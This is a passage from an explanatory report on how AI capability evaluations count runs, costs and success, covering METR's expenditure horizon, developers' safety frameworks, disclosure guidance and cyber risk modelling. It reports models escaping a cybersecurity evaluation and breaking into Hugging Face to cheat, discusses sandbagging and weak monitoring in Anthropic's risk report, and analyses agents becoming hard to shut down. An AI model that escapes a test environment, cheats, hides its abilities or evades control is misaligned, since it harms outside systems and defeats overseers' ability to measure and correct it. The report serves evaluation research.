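Here M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, H the cost of doing the task by hand, and w the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work to a professional's. On average, a task cost $361 by hand and a review cost $86. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, and experts preferred its work in 39% of the comparisons.

With review and rework included, the expected cost of using GPT-5 is about $307, which makes the professional's work only 1.18 times cheaper. Comparing only the model's cost (M) with the professional's (H) makes GPT-5 look 474 times cheaper. A free model would save almost nothing more, because review makes up 99% of the cost of an attempt.

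Trying the model first saves money only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 24% here. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so trying it first made the work about 11% more expensive. If the professional instead kept asking for a new version until one succeeded, the expected cost per success, including checking, would be (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 this is about $222, and working by hand costs 1.63 times as much. For GPT-4o it is nearly twice the cost of working by hand.

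The formula for repeated tries assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every try. On a task the model can't do, the professional would review one useless output after another. On other tasks the formula overestimates the cost because, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, a professional would improve the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing. The published savings match a calculation from averages over all tasks. Models won less often on longer tasks, which cost the most to redo, so calculating the savings task by task would probably show smaller ones.

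Counting only wins sets a high standard for success. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. Someone who needs only an acceptable result would save more than the formula suggests. But the experts judged about 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the formula leaves out the cost of bad results that the reviewer misses. One missed error costing $30,000 in every 500 tasks would cancel GPT-5's saving of $54 per task.

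### People and agents at equal cost

Expected cost per success and GDPval's formula each reduce performance to one number. In July 2026, METR published a catalogue of measures that start from a whole curve, the score s(x) that an agent or a person reaches after spending x. Irregular's first challenge provides such a curve, because x dollars buy x/3.81 runs and the chance of at least one success is pass@k for that number. Suppose a human expert can also solve the challenge with certainty in five hours at $100 an hour, but has nothing to show before then. The measures then compare them as follows:

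| Measure | Agent | Human expert | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending: chance of success with $300 | 74% | 0% | Agent |
| Spending at fixed score: cost of a 95% chance | $667 | $500 | Human |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $500 | Agent |

Comparing scores at fixed spending shows whether the agent or the expert does better on a given budget, and the result can change with the budget. With $500, for example, the agent has an 89% chance of success and the expert has a 100% chance.

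Comparing spending at a fixed score shows which agent reaches a given standard for less money. It helps track costs over time, but it gives no finite figure for an agent that never reaches the standard. The result also depends on the standard chosen, because an agent may be cheap up to a 90% chance of success and expensive at 99%.

The expenditure horizon is the highest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. In the example it is $500, the point at which the expert finishes. A longer horizon means the agent is the better choice for larger projects. METR expects agents to do better at small budgets and people to do better at large ones, because agents tend to run out of ideas sooner. If an agent did better at every budget, there would be no finite horizon, but the ratio of the agent's and the person's costs to reach the same score would still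 be informative.

METR (2026) tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. From interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each improvement, METR concluded that a person needs about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. METR then had six models work on the problem without human help for up to five days, spending up to $10,000 per run, including experiments.

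Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains turned out to be noise when METR timed their solutions again. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but the horizons are not adjusted for this.

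Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have understated the agents' cost several-fold. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments but does not expect a more efficient one to change the horizons dramatically.

The assumed cost of human work matters much more:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
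| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models. The $14,400 is also more than METR spent on a run, so it depends on what the agent would have achieved with more money. The horizon is therefore a rough way to compare agents on one problem, but a poor estimate of how much money an agent saves.

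METR concluded that agents working alone had contributed little compared with people, whose total effort on the contest it valued at $250,000. METR did not measure what people and agents achieve together, which could be better or worse than either alone. The result is also dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which developers had since released.

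### Different attackers and the price of failure

Irregular's $965 is the cost per success with the company's own scaffold. An attacker who has already built good tools may pay less, while one who can't reproduce that scaffold will pay more. Irregular recommends adding a safety margin for attackers with better agents or prompts. Active defences also change the cost, because they lower the success rate and may make each run longer.

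Some failures cost money, and evaluators can add that cost to the formula. At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker fails about 58 times for every success. If each failure costs $100, perhaps because the attacker has to replace a blocked account, the expected cost per success rises from $224 to about $6,000.

Other failures end the attempt altogether, and no budget can buy another try. Suppose each failed run has a probability q of alerting the defenders, who then close the path for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before this happens is

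p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 1.7% and q at 5%, this is 26%, no matter how much money the attacker has. Irregular therefore recommends using expected cost when attackers can try many targets and lose little by failing. For a secret operation against one well-defended system, it considers the chance of success within a few attempts more important.

### Falling prices

Dollar figures also go out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to Irregular's second challenge, the $965 would fall to about $74 after one year and less than $6 after two.

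Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At those rates, the $965 would fall to $13 or to $205 after a year. None of the five benchmarks involves cyberattacks, and costs can fall at very different speeds even within one subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) converts the trends in *Cost-of-Pass* for two sets of mathematics problems into yearly declines of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold.

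Other ways of measuring prices show much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model at a given score, while Zhu covers the market more widely. An attacker who switches to the cheapest adequate model would be closer to the situation Roodman and Bye describe.

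Irregular suggests rerunning evaluations regularly, or reporting tokens as well as dollars so that readers can update the cost. With a token count, readers can adjust the cost for lower token prices, but they need a new test to learn whether a newer model uses fewer tokens or succeeds more often.

Lower model prices do not reduce the cost of human work. If human checking cost $10 per output on the second challenge, it would add $240 to the cost of each success. A 13-fold fall in the price of running the model would then cut the total from $1,205 to about $314, less than a fourfold drop. Further price cuts could not bring the total below $240 without a higher success rate or cheaper checking.

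## What safety frameworks, system cards and official guidance ask evaluators to count

The effort and resources a success requires depend on who is trying, so evaluators have to decide whose skill and budget to assume. Leading developers do this in safety frameworks, published policies that define capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. The main ones are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the European Union, the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses many of the same topics. Developers who sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. None of the three companies commits to a number of runs, a token budget or a number of hours of expert work.

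### How hard the testers should try

OpenAI has the most detailed standard of the three. Its tests should come close to what the adversary in its threat model (its account of who might cause harm and how) could get out of the model. OpenAI describes this goal as the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Testers use the highest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same.

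These rules cover the quality of the set-up but not the number of runs. Ten runs with the best scaffold can easily miss a rare success that an attacker with two hundred runs would get. To meet OpenAI's goal, testers would have to estimate how many runs the adversary could make and report pass@k with k set to that number, but OpenAI does not tell them how.

Google is less specific. It seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that it tests both the model and the systems people will probably build with it. (Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it works, so it includes larger token budgets.) Google accepts that others may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative.

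It makes an exception for machine learning research. Google does not expect any other group to work much harder at this than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence of what its models can do. Its researchers' daily work then serves as an expert-assisted test, with far more hours of skilled effort than any evaluation could include. But this evidence comes late, because it shows only what people have already achieved with the model, and a better scaffold might achieve more next month.

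Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included spending 1% of compute on elicitation. This rule is easy to check, but it doesn't take into account what an attacker could spend. If the computing to train a model cost $100 million, 1% would be $1 million, far more than a lone beginner could spend and far less than a state could. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods may become outdated. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current text no longer contains that requirement either. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

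Testers have also fallen short of the written standard. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best. Anthropic believed the risk of badly underestimating its models was low, but best-of-N can raise a low success rate several times over when the tester can recognise a success. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, so that testers would not have to rush.

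Developers who sign the EU code must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment. They must also match the scaffolds and tools of the model's expected use. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter sets three further requirements, according to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government institutes. Evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds under real-world conditions) and reproducibility. An evaluation that instantly marks laboratory plans as right or wrong would have trouble meeting the requirement for external validity, and one that keeps no record of its prompts would not be reproducible.

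In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

Many companies have no rule on elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such rules in the policies of seven companies, and provisions on accountability in those of twelve. It counts Anthropic among the seven, which fits the company's earlier policies better than its current one.

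### Whose success counts

The frameworks describe the assumed attacker most fully for biological and chemical weapons:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background, making known weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or no human at all | Not stated |
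| Google, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities | The best AI models of 2023 |

A trial with beginners is therefore suited to OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, but it provides little evidence about the two thresholds that assume experts. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team with experts could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, who it thinks may number in the hundreds. The closest test is an expert-assisted one, such as the crop disease exercise in which biologists worked with prompting specialists.

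In an uplift trial, a control group that uses today's internet may get AI-written answers from an ordinary search engine unless the researchers block them. The trial then measures how much a new model adds to the AI help that everyone already has. OpenAI's High threshold and Google's uplift level 1 refer to the larger gap between the new model and a world without such help. A trial could therefore find no uplift over the current internet even if the model is well above the company's threshold as written.

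The cyber thresholds describe the attack, not the attacker. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". That phrase excludes a run in which an expert chose the model's next steps, but not a success that came after 199 failures. A model meets Google's threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm, and the threshold does not specify the attacker's resources. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company tests for the ability and reports the results separately.

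Cost appears in all three frameworks, though mostly for AI research. Google's highest threshold is a model that can do the work of any of its teams of AI researchers at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Anthropic's equivalent is a model that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Suppose a team completes a project for $10,000, while an agent costs $2,000 per run and succeeds once in ten runs. The expected cost per success is $20,000, which is within Anthropic's limit but probably not within Google's. A tester who counted only the successful run would conclude that the agent cost $2,000, a fifth of what the team cost. OpenAI applies cost more broadly. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that nobody could have caused the same harm with older tools at that scale, with those skills or "for that cost".

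### How much room to leave for error

Since attackers may get more out of a model than testers did, a developer can act before tests show that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the threshold. In 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish such a buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It then dropped the number, reasoning that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

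Anthropic's sixfold buffer may also have been too small. If Anthropic meant six times the training compute, better prompts and scaffolds alone could use up the buffer, since AISI cites an estimate that they are equivalent to five to twenty times as much compute.

Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, which should warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment, but it gives no figure for the gap between the two. Suppose the critical level corresponds to attacks that take a human expert 40 hours, the models' time horizon doubles every four months, and full assessments are eight months apart. The horizon could grow fourfold between assessments, so the alert threshold should be 10 hours. If users could double the horizon again with better scaffolds, the threshold should be 5 hours.

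When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be easier than the dangerous task it stands for. But it also lets Google change its own threshold after a model has reached it, so outsiders would need to see both the old threshold and the reasons for the new one.

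OpenAI decides in advance which scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of its leaders then weighs all the evidence and can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. If the automated scores are below the preset levels, the group may decide that no further action is necessary. A test with too few runs or too small a token budget could therefore lead the group to stop before ordering more thorough tests. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a "lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but it does not explain how.

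The EU code requires a safety margin to cover uncertainties, including under-elicitation. It lets the developer decide how large the margin should be.

All three companies also provide for new tests when circumstances change. OpenAI's triggers include letting customers fine-tune a model and releasing its weights, and the company monitors for better elicitation techniques. Google reassesses a new version if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models. Of these commitments, only OpenAI's monitoring of elicitation techniques clearly covers an unchanged model whose users have learned to get more from it.

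### What developers disclose

When developers release a model, they describe its tests in a system card. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each kind of risk and the reasons for its decision, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic promises to describe its evaluations and their results in its risk reports. Neither company specifically promises to report the number of runs, the prompts testers discarded or the hours they worked, so the people who write each card decide whether to include them.

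The main conclusions in a system card are often comparisons. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Readers need to know the success rule to interpret this comparison, because a different rule can change how the models rank, as it did on Li and colleagues' office tasks. An attacker who can easily retry would care about the ranking by pass@k.

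Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known biological weapons but not novel ones, partly because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard evaluators tried to get around those weaknesses. A weakness will probably hinder an attacker too if it persisted after a prompting specialist worked on it for two days, but it may not if nobody tried a second prompt. The crop exercise helps readers judge that effort, since Anthropic stated that each team had 16 hours and described the people in it.

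Model announcements usually give less detail about effort than system cards do. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) includes among its headline results that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check a formalised proof, so the result itself is secure. But the running time does not show how many earlier runs failed, how many agents worked in parallel or how much the engineers helped, and anyone who wants to repeat the feat with another theorem needs to know all of these.

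Reporting a token budget only as a total leaves a similar gap. The new models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a run of 10 million tokens would cost $80 to $400 at list price, depending on the mix. To work out the cost per success, readers need either separate input and output counts or the bill.

A model can get the right answer by cheating. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation, broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A scoring program that checks only for the right answer would count such a run as a success. The break-in demonstrates a more alarming ability than the test was meant to measure, but it does not show that the models could solve the original tasks. The success rule therefore has to state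 how to count runs in which the model cheated.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that the company's own models might act against its wishes. The report first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. This claim puts an upper bound on ability, and evaluations have most trouble supporting claims of that kind. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and adds that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

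METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

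METR could agree that the risk was low, given everything it knew about current models, and still find the evidence inadequate because it doubted that the same tests would have given a different result if the risk had been high. More runs would reduce the role of chance but would not remove that doubt, because a model that recognises a test and holds back can do so in every run. Researchers call this sandbagging. To deal with it, OpenAI proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a "conservative upper bound" on what the model can do.

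In discussing the later system card for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the higher threshold for biology, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### What official guidance asks for

The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, makes the most detailed official requests for disclosure. Its document builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The network takes three test-design principles from NIST: results should be comparable between models, conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and testers should weigh thoroughness against cost.

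The first two principles can conflict. If every model gets the same prompt, it may suit one of them badly and reveal little about what that model could do. The network's solution is that evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompts and settings to each model if they want to find its best performance.

The network asks evaluators to run several trials of each item and to document how many. They should also state how they combined the trials into a score, because the method changes what the score measures. Suppose a model gets five tries at a question and answers correctly 30% of the time. Its average score is 30%, but it has an 83% chance of at least one correct answer and a 16% chance of at least three. A reader who knows only that there were five trials, and not how they were combined, can't tell which of these figures the evaluators reported. The network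 suggests average accuracy for typical use and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

Evaluators should record every change they make to the prompts, including settings they discard, along with the reason for each change and its effect. They should also divide the test items into three separate sets: two to five items to inspect by hand, 70–80% to tune the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score.

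This split removes the error from choosing the luckiest prompt but makes the final score noisier. With 100 items and a true success rate of 30%, a final set of 25 items has a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 4.6 for all 100. That is about as large as the 8.6-point selection error in the earlier example, which took the best of 20 prompts. Running more trials per item removes only part of the noise, because the score still depends on which items ended up in the final set. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more. For a small benchmark, evaluators could tune on fewer items or write new ones for the final test.

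The network also wants evaluators to report the model version, the company that served the model, the reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers), whether safeguards were active and any attempts to get around them. It considers preregistration best practice and defines it as agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before starting work on the model. A team that fixes k and the success rule in advance cannot pick the most convenient figure afterwards.

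The document covers only tests that a program or another model grades, and leaves agents, expert assessments and uplift studies to other texts. It therefore mentions token budgets only briefly, citing AISI's work on cyber tasks. The network does not ask evaluators to report how many hours they spent on prompts. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps a team with little money should put first.

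In a guide for CSIS, Musheno argues that how much a model helps depends on the resources a person already has. The same model may supply the last thing a well-equipped laboratory needs and leave a beginner far from success. Evaluators should therefore state which resources they assumed the user had and which human interventions and physical obstacles remain. Irregular also wants them to report what they spent, including on tasks the model never solved.

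Together, these sources ask for most of what a reader needs to interpret a result:

| What to report | What a reader cannot do without it | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs per task | Judge the role of luck, or what zero successes prove | International Network |
| Success rule | Tell an average from the best of several tries | International Network |
| Prompts and settings tried, including discarded ones | Estimate how much of the score is selection | International Network |
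| Reasoning effort, model version and provider | Repeat the test | International Network |
| Safeguards and attempts to get around them | Tell a refusal from an inability | International Network |
| The assumed user's skills and resources | Decide to whom the result applies | CSIS |
| Human help that is still necessary | Separate the model's work from the expert's | CSIS |
| Tokens and money spent, including on tools, human help and unsolved tasks | Calculate or update the cost per success | Irregular |

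The limit on tokens and submissions in each run belongs with these items, as does the time people spent refining the prompt and scaffold before the counted runs. Many of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined left out the limit. Irregular's request covers the refining time only as part of total spending, which does not show whether the score was still rising when the team stopped.

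## How the choice of measure changes a threshold judgment

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once its model can break into systems like the practice server. Evaluators run the model 100 times with a simple prompt, at $4 a run, and it gets in twice. They then spend 20 hours improving the prompt, and the model gets in six times in another 100 runs. In a separate trial, 100 beginners each have up to 40 hours to break in. Fifty of them can ask the model for advice in a chat window but must type every command themselves, and the other 50 have only the internet. Six people succeed with the model and four without it.

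These results are fictional. So are the cut-offs in the following table, but a sensible evaluator could defend any of them:

| Measure | Cut-off | Simple prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | At least 10% | 2%, not crossed | 6%, not crossed |
| At least one success in 30 runs (pass@30) | At least 50% | 45%, not crossed | 84%, crossed |
| Expected cost per success, before labour | At most $1,000 | $200, crossed | $67, crossed |

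In the user trial, the success rates of 12% and 8% do not differ significantly, so a developer whose rule requires a significant effect would add no safeguards. Depending on the measure it chose, the developer could report that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold without misstating any result.

At $100 an hour, the prompt work adds $2,000, so a first success with the improved prompt exceeds the $1,000 limit. An attacker who wants to enter one server can still use the simple prompt and pay $200, so evaluators who use cost as their measure should report the cheapest route to success they know of.

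The number of runs in the at-least-once measure matters just as much. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of runs used in several published evaluations: 10 for OpenAI's o1 in a report by the UK and US government institutes, 12 for o3 and o4-mini in OpenAI's own system card, and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's. With the improved prompt, the fictional model would score 46% with 10 runs, 52% with 12 and 84% with 30, so it would cross a 50% cut-off only with 12 or 30.

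The result is also uncertain because two successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%, which puts pass@30 between 17% and 89%. Under METR's 2024 example protocol for evaluating autonomous AI systems, if the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, evaluators must either keep running the tasks until it no longer does, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. Under that rule, the developer could not use the 45% estimate to justify doing nothing.

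METR also warned against asking only whether a model succeeded at least once. If two evaluators each ran the fictional model 30 times with the simple prompt, about half the time one would see a success and the other wouldn't. A developer who repeated the 30-run test whenever it produced a success would get a test with no successes by the second try 79% of the time. Estimating the success rate from all available runs and calculating pass@30 from it removes much of this noise and leaves less room for picking a convenient result.

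### Matching the measure to the threat

The right measure depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails and how the attacker learns that an attempt has worked. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset or copy and targets that keep a record of earlier attempts. A program on the attacker's own computer and a stolen file of hashed passwords are both of the first kind. A login page that locks the account after several failures is of the second.

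When retries are cheap and success is obvious, the threshold judgment should be based on at-least-once success and cost. Irregular points out that defenders have to distinguish real threats from failed attacks and harmless traffic, and that thorough monitoring can cost them more than the attackers spend. The fictional model with the simple prompt is already useful to criminals who have many possible targets, since thirty runs cost only $120.

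When one failure alerts the target, single-run success should decide. Most real targets are somewhere in between, and the chance of getting in before the defenders notice depends on how often a failed try gives the attacker away:

| Chance that a failed try alerts the defenders | Simple prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% | 39% |
| 1% | 67% | 86% |

The prompt work triples the attacker's chances against the most watchful target but raises them by less than a third against the least watchful. Evaluators worried about well-defended targets therefore have the most reason to spend time on elicitation.

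Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can also gather information about a system and build a copy to practise on. If the copy is exact, they can run the model on it hundreds of times, then use on the real server only an attack that worked on the copy. At-least-once success then matters again, even though the real server allows only one try. The single-run rate still applies to whatever the attacker could not copy, such as the alertness of the staff.

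A change to a model can make it look more dangerous on one measure and less dangerous on the other. Wei and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on 33 of its own successful runs at beginners' hacking tasks. A short round of training improved its results on new tasks. A longer round raised single-run success on the practice tasks but lowered the chance of at least one success in many runs, on both practice and new tasks, because the model's attempts had become more alike. The longer training would therefore be more useful than the shorter to someone who gets one try, at least on tasks like the practice ones, but less useful to someone who gets ten.

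When each try takes weeks of physical work, the threshold judgment should be based on time to success with human users. Suppose the fictional success rates were for plans for a laboratory procedure, and each plan took three weeks to test. Thirty tries in a row would take 90 weeks, so few small groups would make enough tries to have the 45% or 84% chance of success given by pass@30. The expected wait for a success would be 150 weeks with the simple prompt and 50 with the improved one, even if the laboratory workers made no mistakes. A trial with real users includes their mistakes and the time they lose on bad plans.

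A small trial that finds no significant effect is only weak evidence of safety. In the fictional trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to +16 percentage points, so the model could have tripled the success rate from 8% to 24%. The researchers would have needed nearly 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 8% to 12%. The trial also matters less for the server, because the participants used a chat window, while an attacker with $120 can let the model type the commands.

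### Misuse and autonomous action

A malicious user can do what the evaluators did, including spending 20 hours on the prompt and picking out the run that worked. Evaluations of misuse should therefore include human help, up to what the assumed attacker could supply. A model acting alone has nobody to correct its mistakes or choose among its outputs, so if an expert did these things during the test, the result overstates what the model could do by itself.

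METR's protocol covers systems that complete harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. A person may still start such a system, for example a thief who steals the model's weights and fine-tunes it for the purpose. The protocol also covers systems that hire or manipulate people to help them. A model's ability includes help it obtains for itself, but not help from the evaluators.

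The improved prompt should count only if someone would have written it in the scenario being assessed. A thief who wanted the model to attack servers unsupervised could first spend the 20 hours improving the prompt, so 6% is the better estimate for that case. If a model acted against the wishes of the people running it, nobody would have improved the prompt for the attack, and the evaluators should start from 2%.

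The model might then improve its own instructions. Wei and colleagues had a model read the record of each failed run and rewrite the task prompt for the next one. It solved more tasks this way than by repeating the original prompt the same number of times, and its only outside help was a signal showing whether it had succeeded. Evaluators can include this ability by giving the model the whole budget and letting it decide how to use it. METR suggested something similar for tasks where a single success is enough, such as building a bioweapon. The agent would get about ten times the usual resources and choose between parallel tries, retries and one long attempt.

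METR used the average success rate for most of its tasks, which were routine jobs that a system would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that completes each job 90% of the time gets through 24 in a row only 8% of the time, and raising its success rate on each job to 99% increases that to only 79%. By this reasoning, a model with a 6% success rate is far from able to sustain itself.

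The argument assumes that one failure breaks the chain. If the fictional model could recognise each failure and try again, up to 100 times per job, it would complete all 24 jobs about 95% of the time, at an expected cost of roughly $1,600. Average success is therefore the right measure for jobs where a failure does lasting damage or goes unnoticed, such as a payment to the wrong account, but it understates the risk for jobs that the model can check and repeat in private.

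User trials reveal little about autonomous action because they compare people who have the model with people who don't, and a model escaping control has no human-only version. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about its own method, which normally starts from the level of risk without AI.

### Attempts in a quantitative risk model

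A capability threshold does not state how much harm a model would cause. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, estimate the harm directly. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

They first estimate each factor for a world without AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and a computer draws many random combinations from those ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

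*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. For a narrow type of attack on smaller firms, the paper's most likely values without AI are 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year. About 10% of attempts succeed technically, and about 30% of those victims pay. That makes 200 successful attacks and 60 ransoms a year. The criminals hope for an average of about $100,000 per ransom.

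An attempt in this model is an attack on one firm, which may involve many runs of an AI model. Suppose the ten groups left their 2,000 attacks a year to the fictional model with the simple prompt. With one run per attack, they would get into 40 firms. With up to 30 runs per attack, they would get into about 909, and the runs would cost at most $240,000. An evaluator must count the extra runs in either the number of attempts or the chance of success, not both. Multiplying all 60,000 runs by the 45% chance that 30 runs give would produce about 27,000 break-ins, more than 13 times the number of firms attacked.

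The definition of a solved task also affects the estimate. In the methodology, the experts assume that a model can do a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The fictional model would therefore count as unable to break into the server with either prompt. But an attacker who can retry unnoticed has a 90% chance of success with 114 runs of the simple prompt ($456) or 38 runs of the improved one ($152). The strict definition makes sense for a user who needs sound advice at every step. For tasks where success is obvious, evaluators could instead ask whether the model and its retries together succeed nine times in ten.

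The number of attempts per actor was not the largest contributor to the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. The stated reasons were that more attacks attract the police and require more infrastructure. This finding deserves little weight because the estimates came mostly from a language model playing the part of cybersecurity experts. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the model's estimates for quantities, as opposed to probabilities, were up to 70% lower than theirs.

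Better agents may also have removed one of the limits behind the estimate. Murray and colleagues estimated that a ten-person group could carry out about 150 attacks a year, partly because an average attack took about five days of one person's work. Sperisen and colleagues' agents have since completed simulated attacks in under an hour each. A group that no longer has to do this work by hand could attack far more firms, if it were willing to accept the attention this would attract.

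The factors also influence one another. One of the calculations behind the figure of 200 attempts uses a group's success rate to estimate how many attacks it would need for an assumed target of about one ransom a month. If AI doubled that rate, the group could earn the same income with half as many attacks. A higher success rate might instead attract new groups, an effect Murray and colleagues acknowledge their methodology leaves out. Multiplying separately estimated factors can therefore make the total too high or too low.

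Weak elicitation only lowers the estimate of harm. Every AI-related factor depends on benchmark scores, so a score that is too low reduces all of them at once. If an attack has three steps and the evaluation understates the chance of success at each by a factor of 1.5, the estimated harm is too low by a factor of about 3.4. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty, if represented explicitly, would outweigh every other parameter. They advise against using their current figures for decisions and see the results as a way for experts to find exactly where they disagree.

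### From success rates to capability levels

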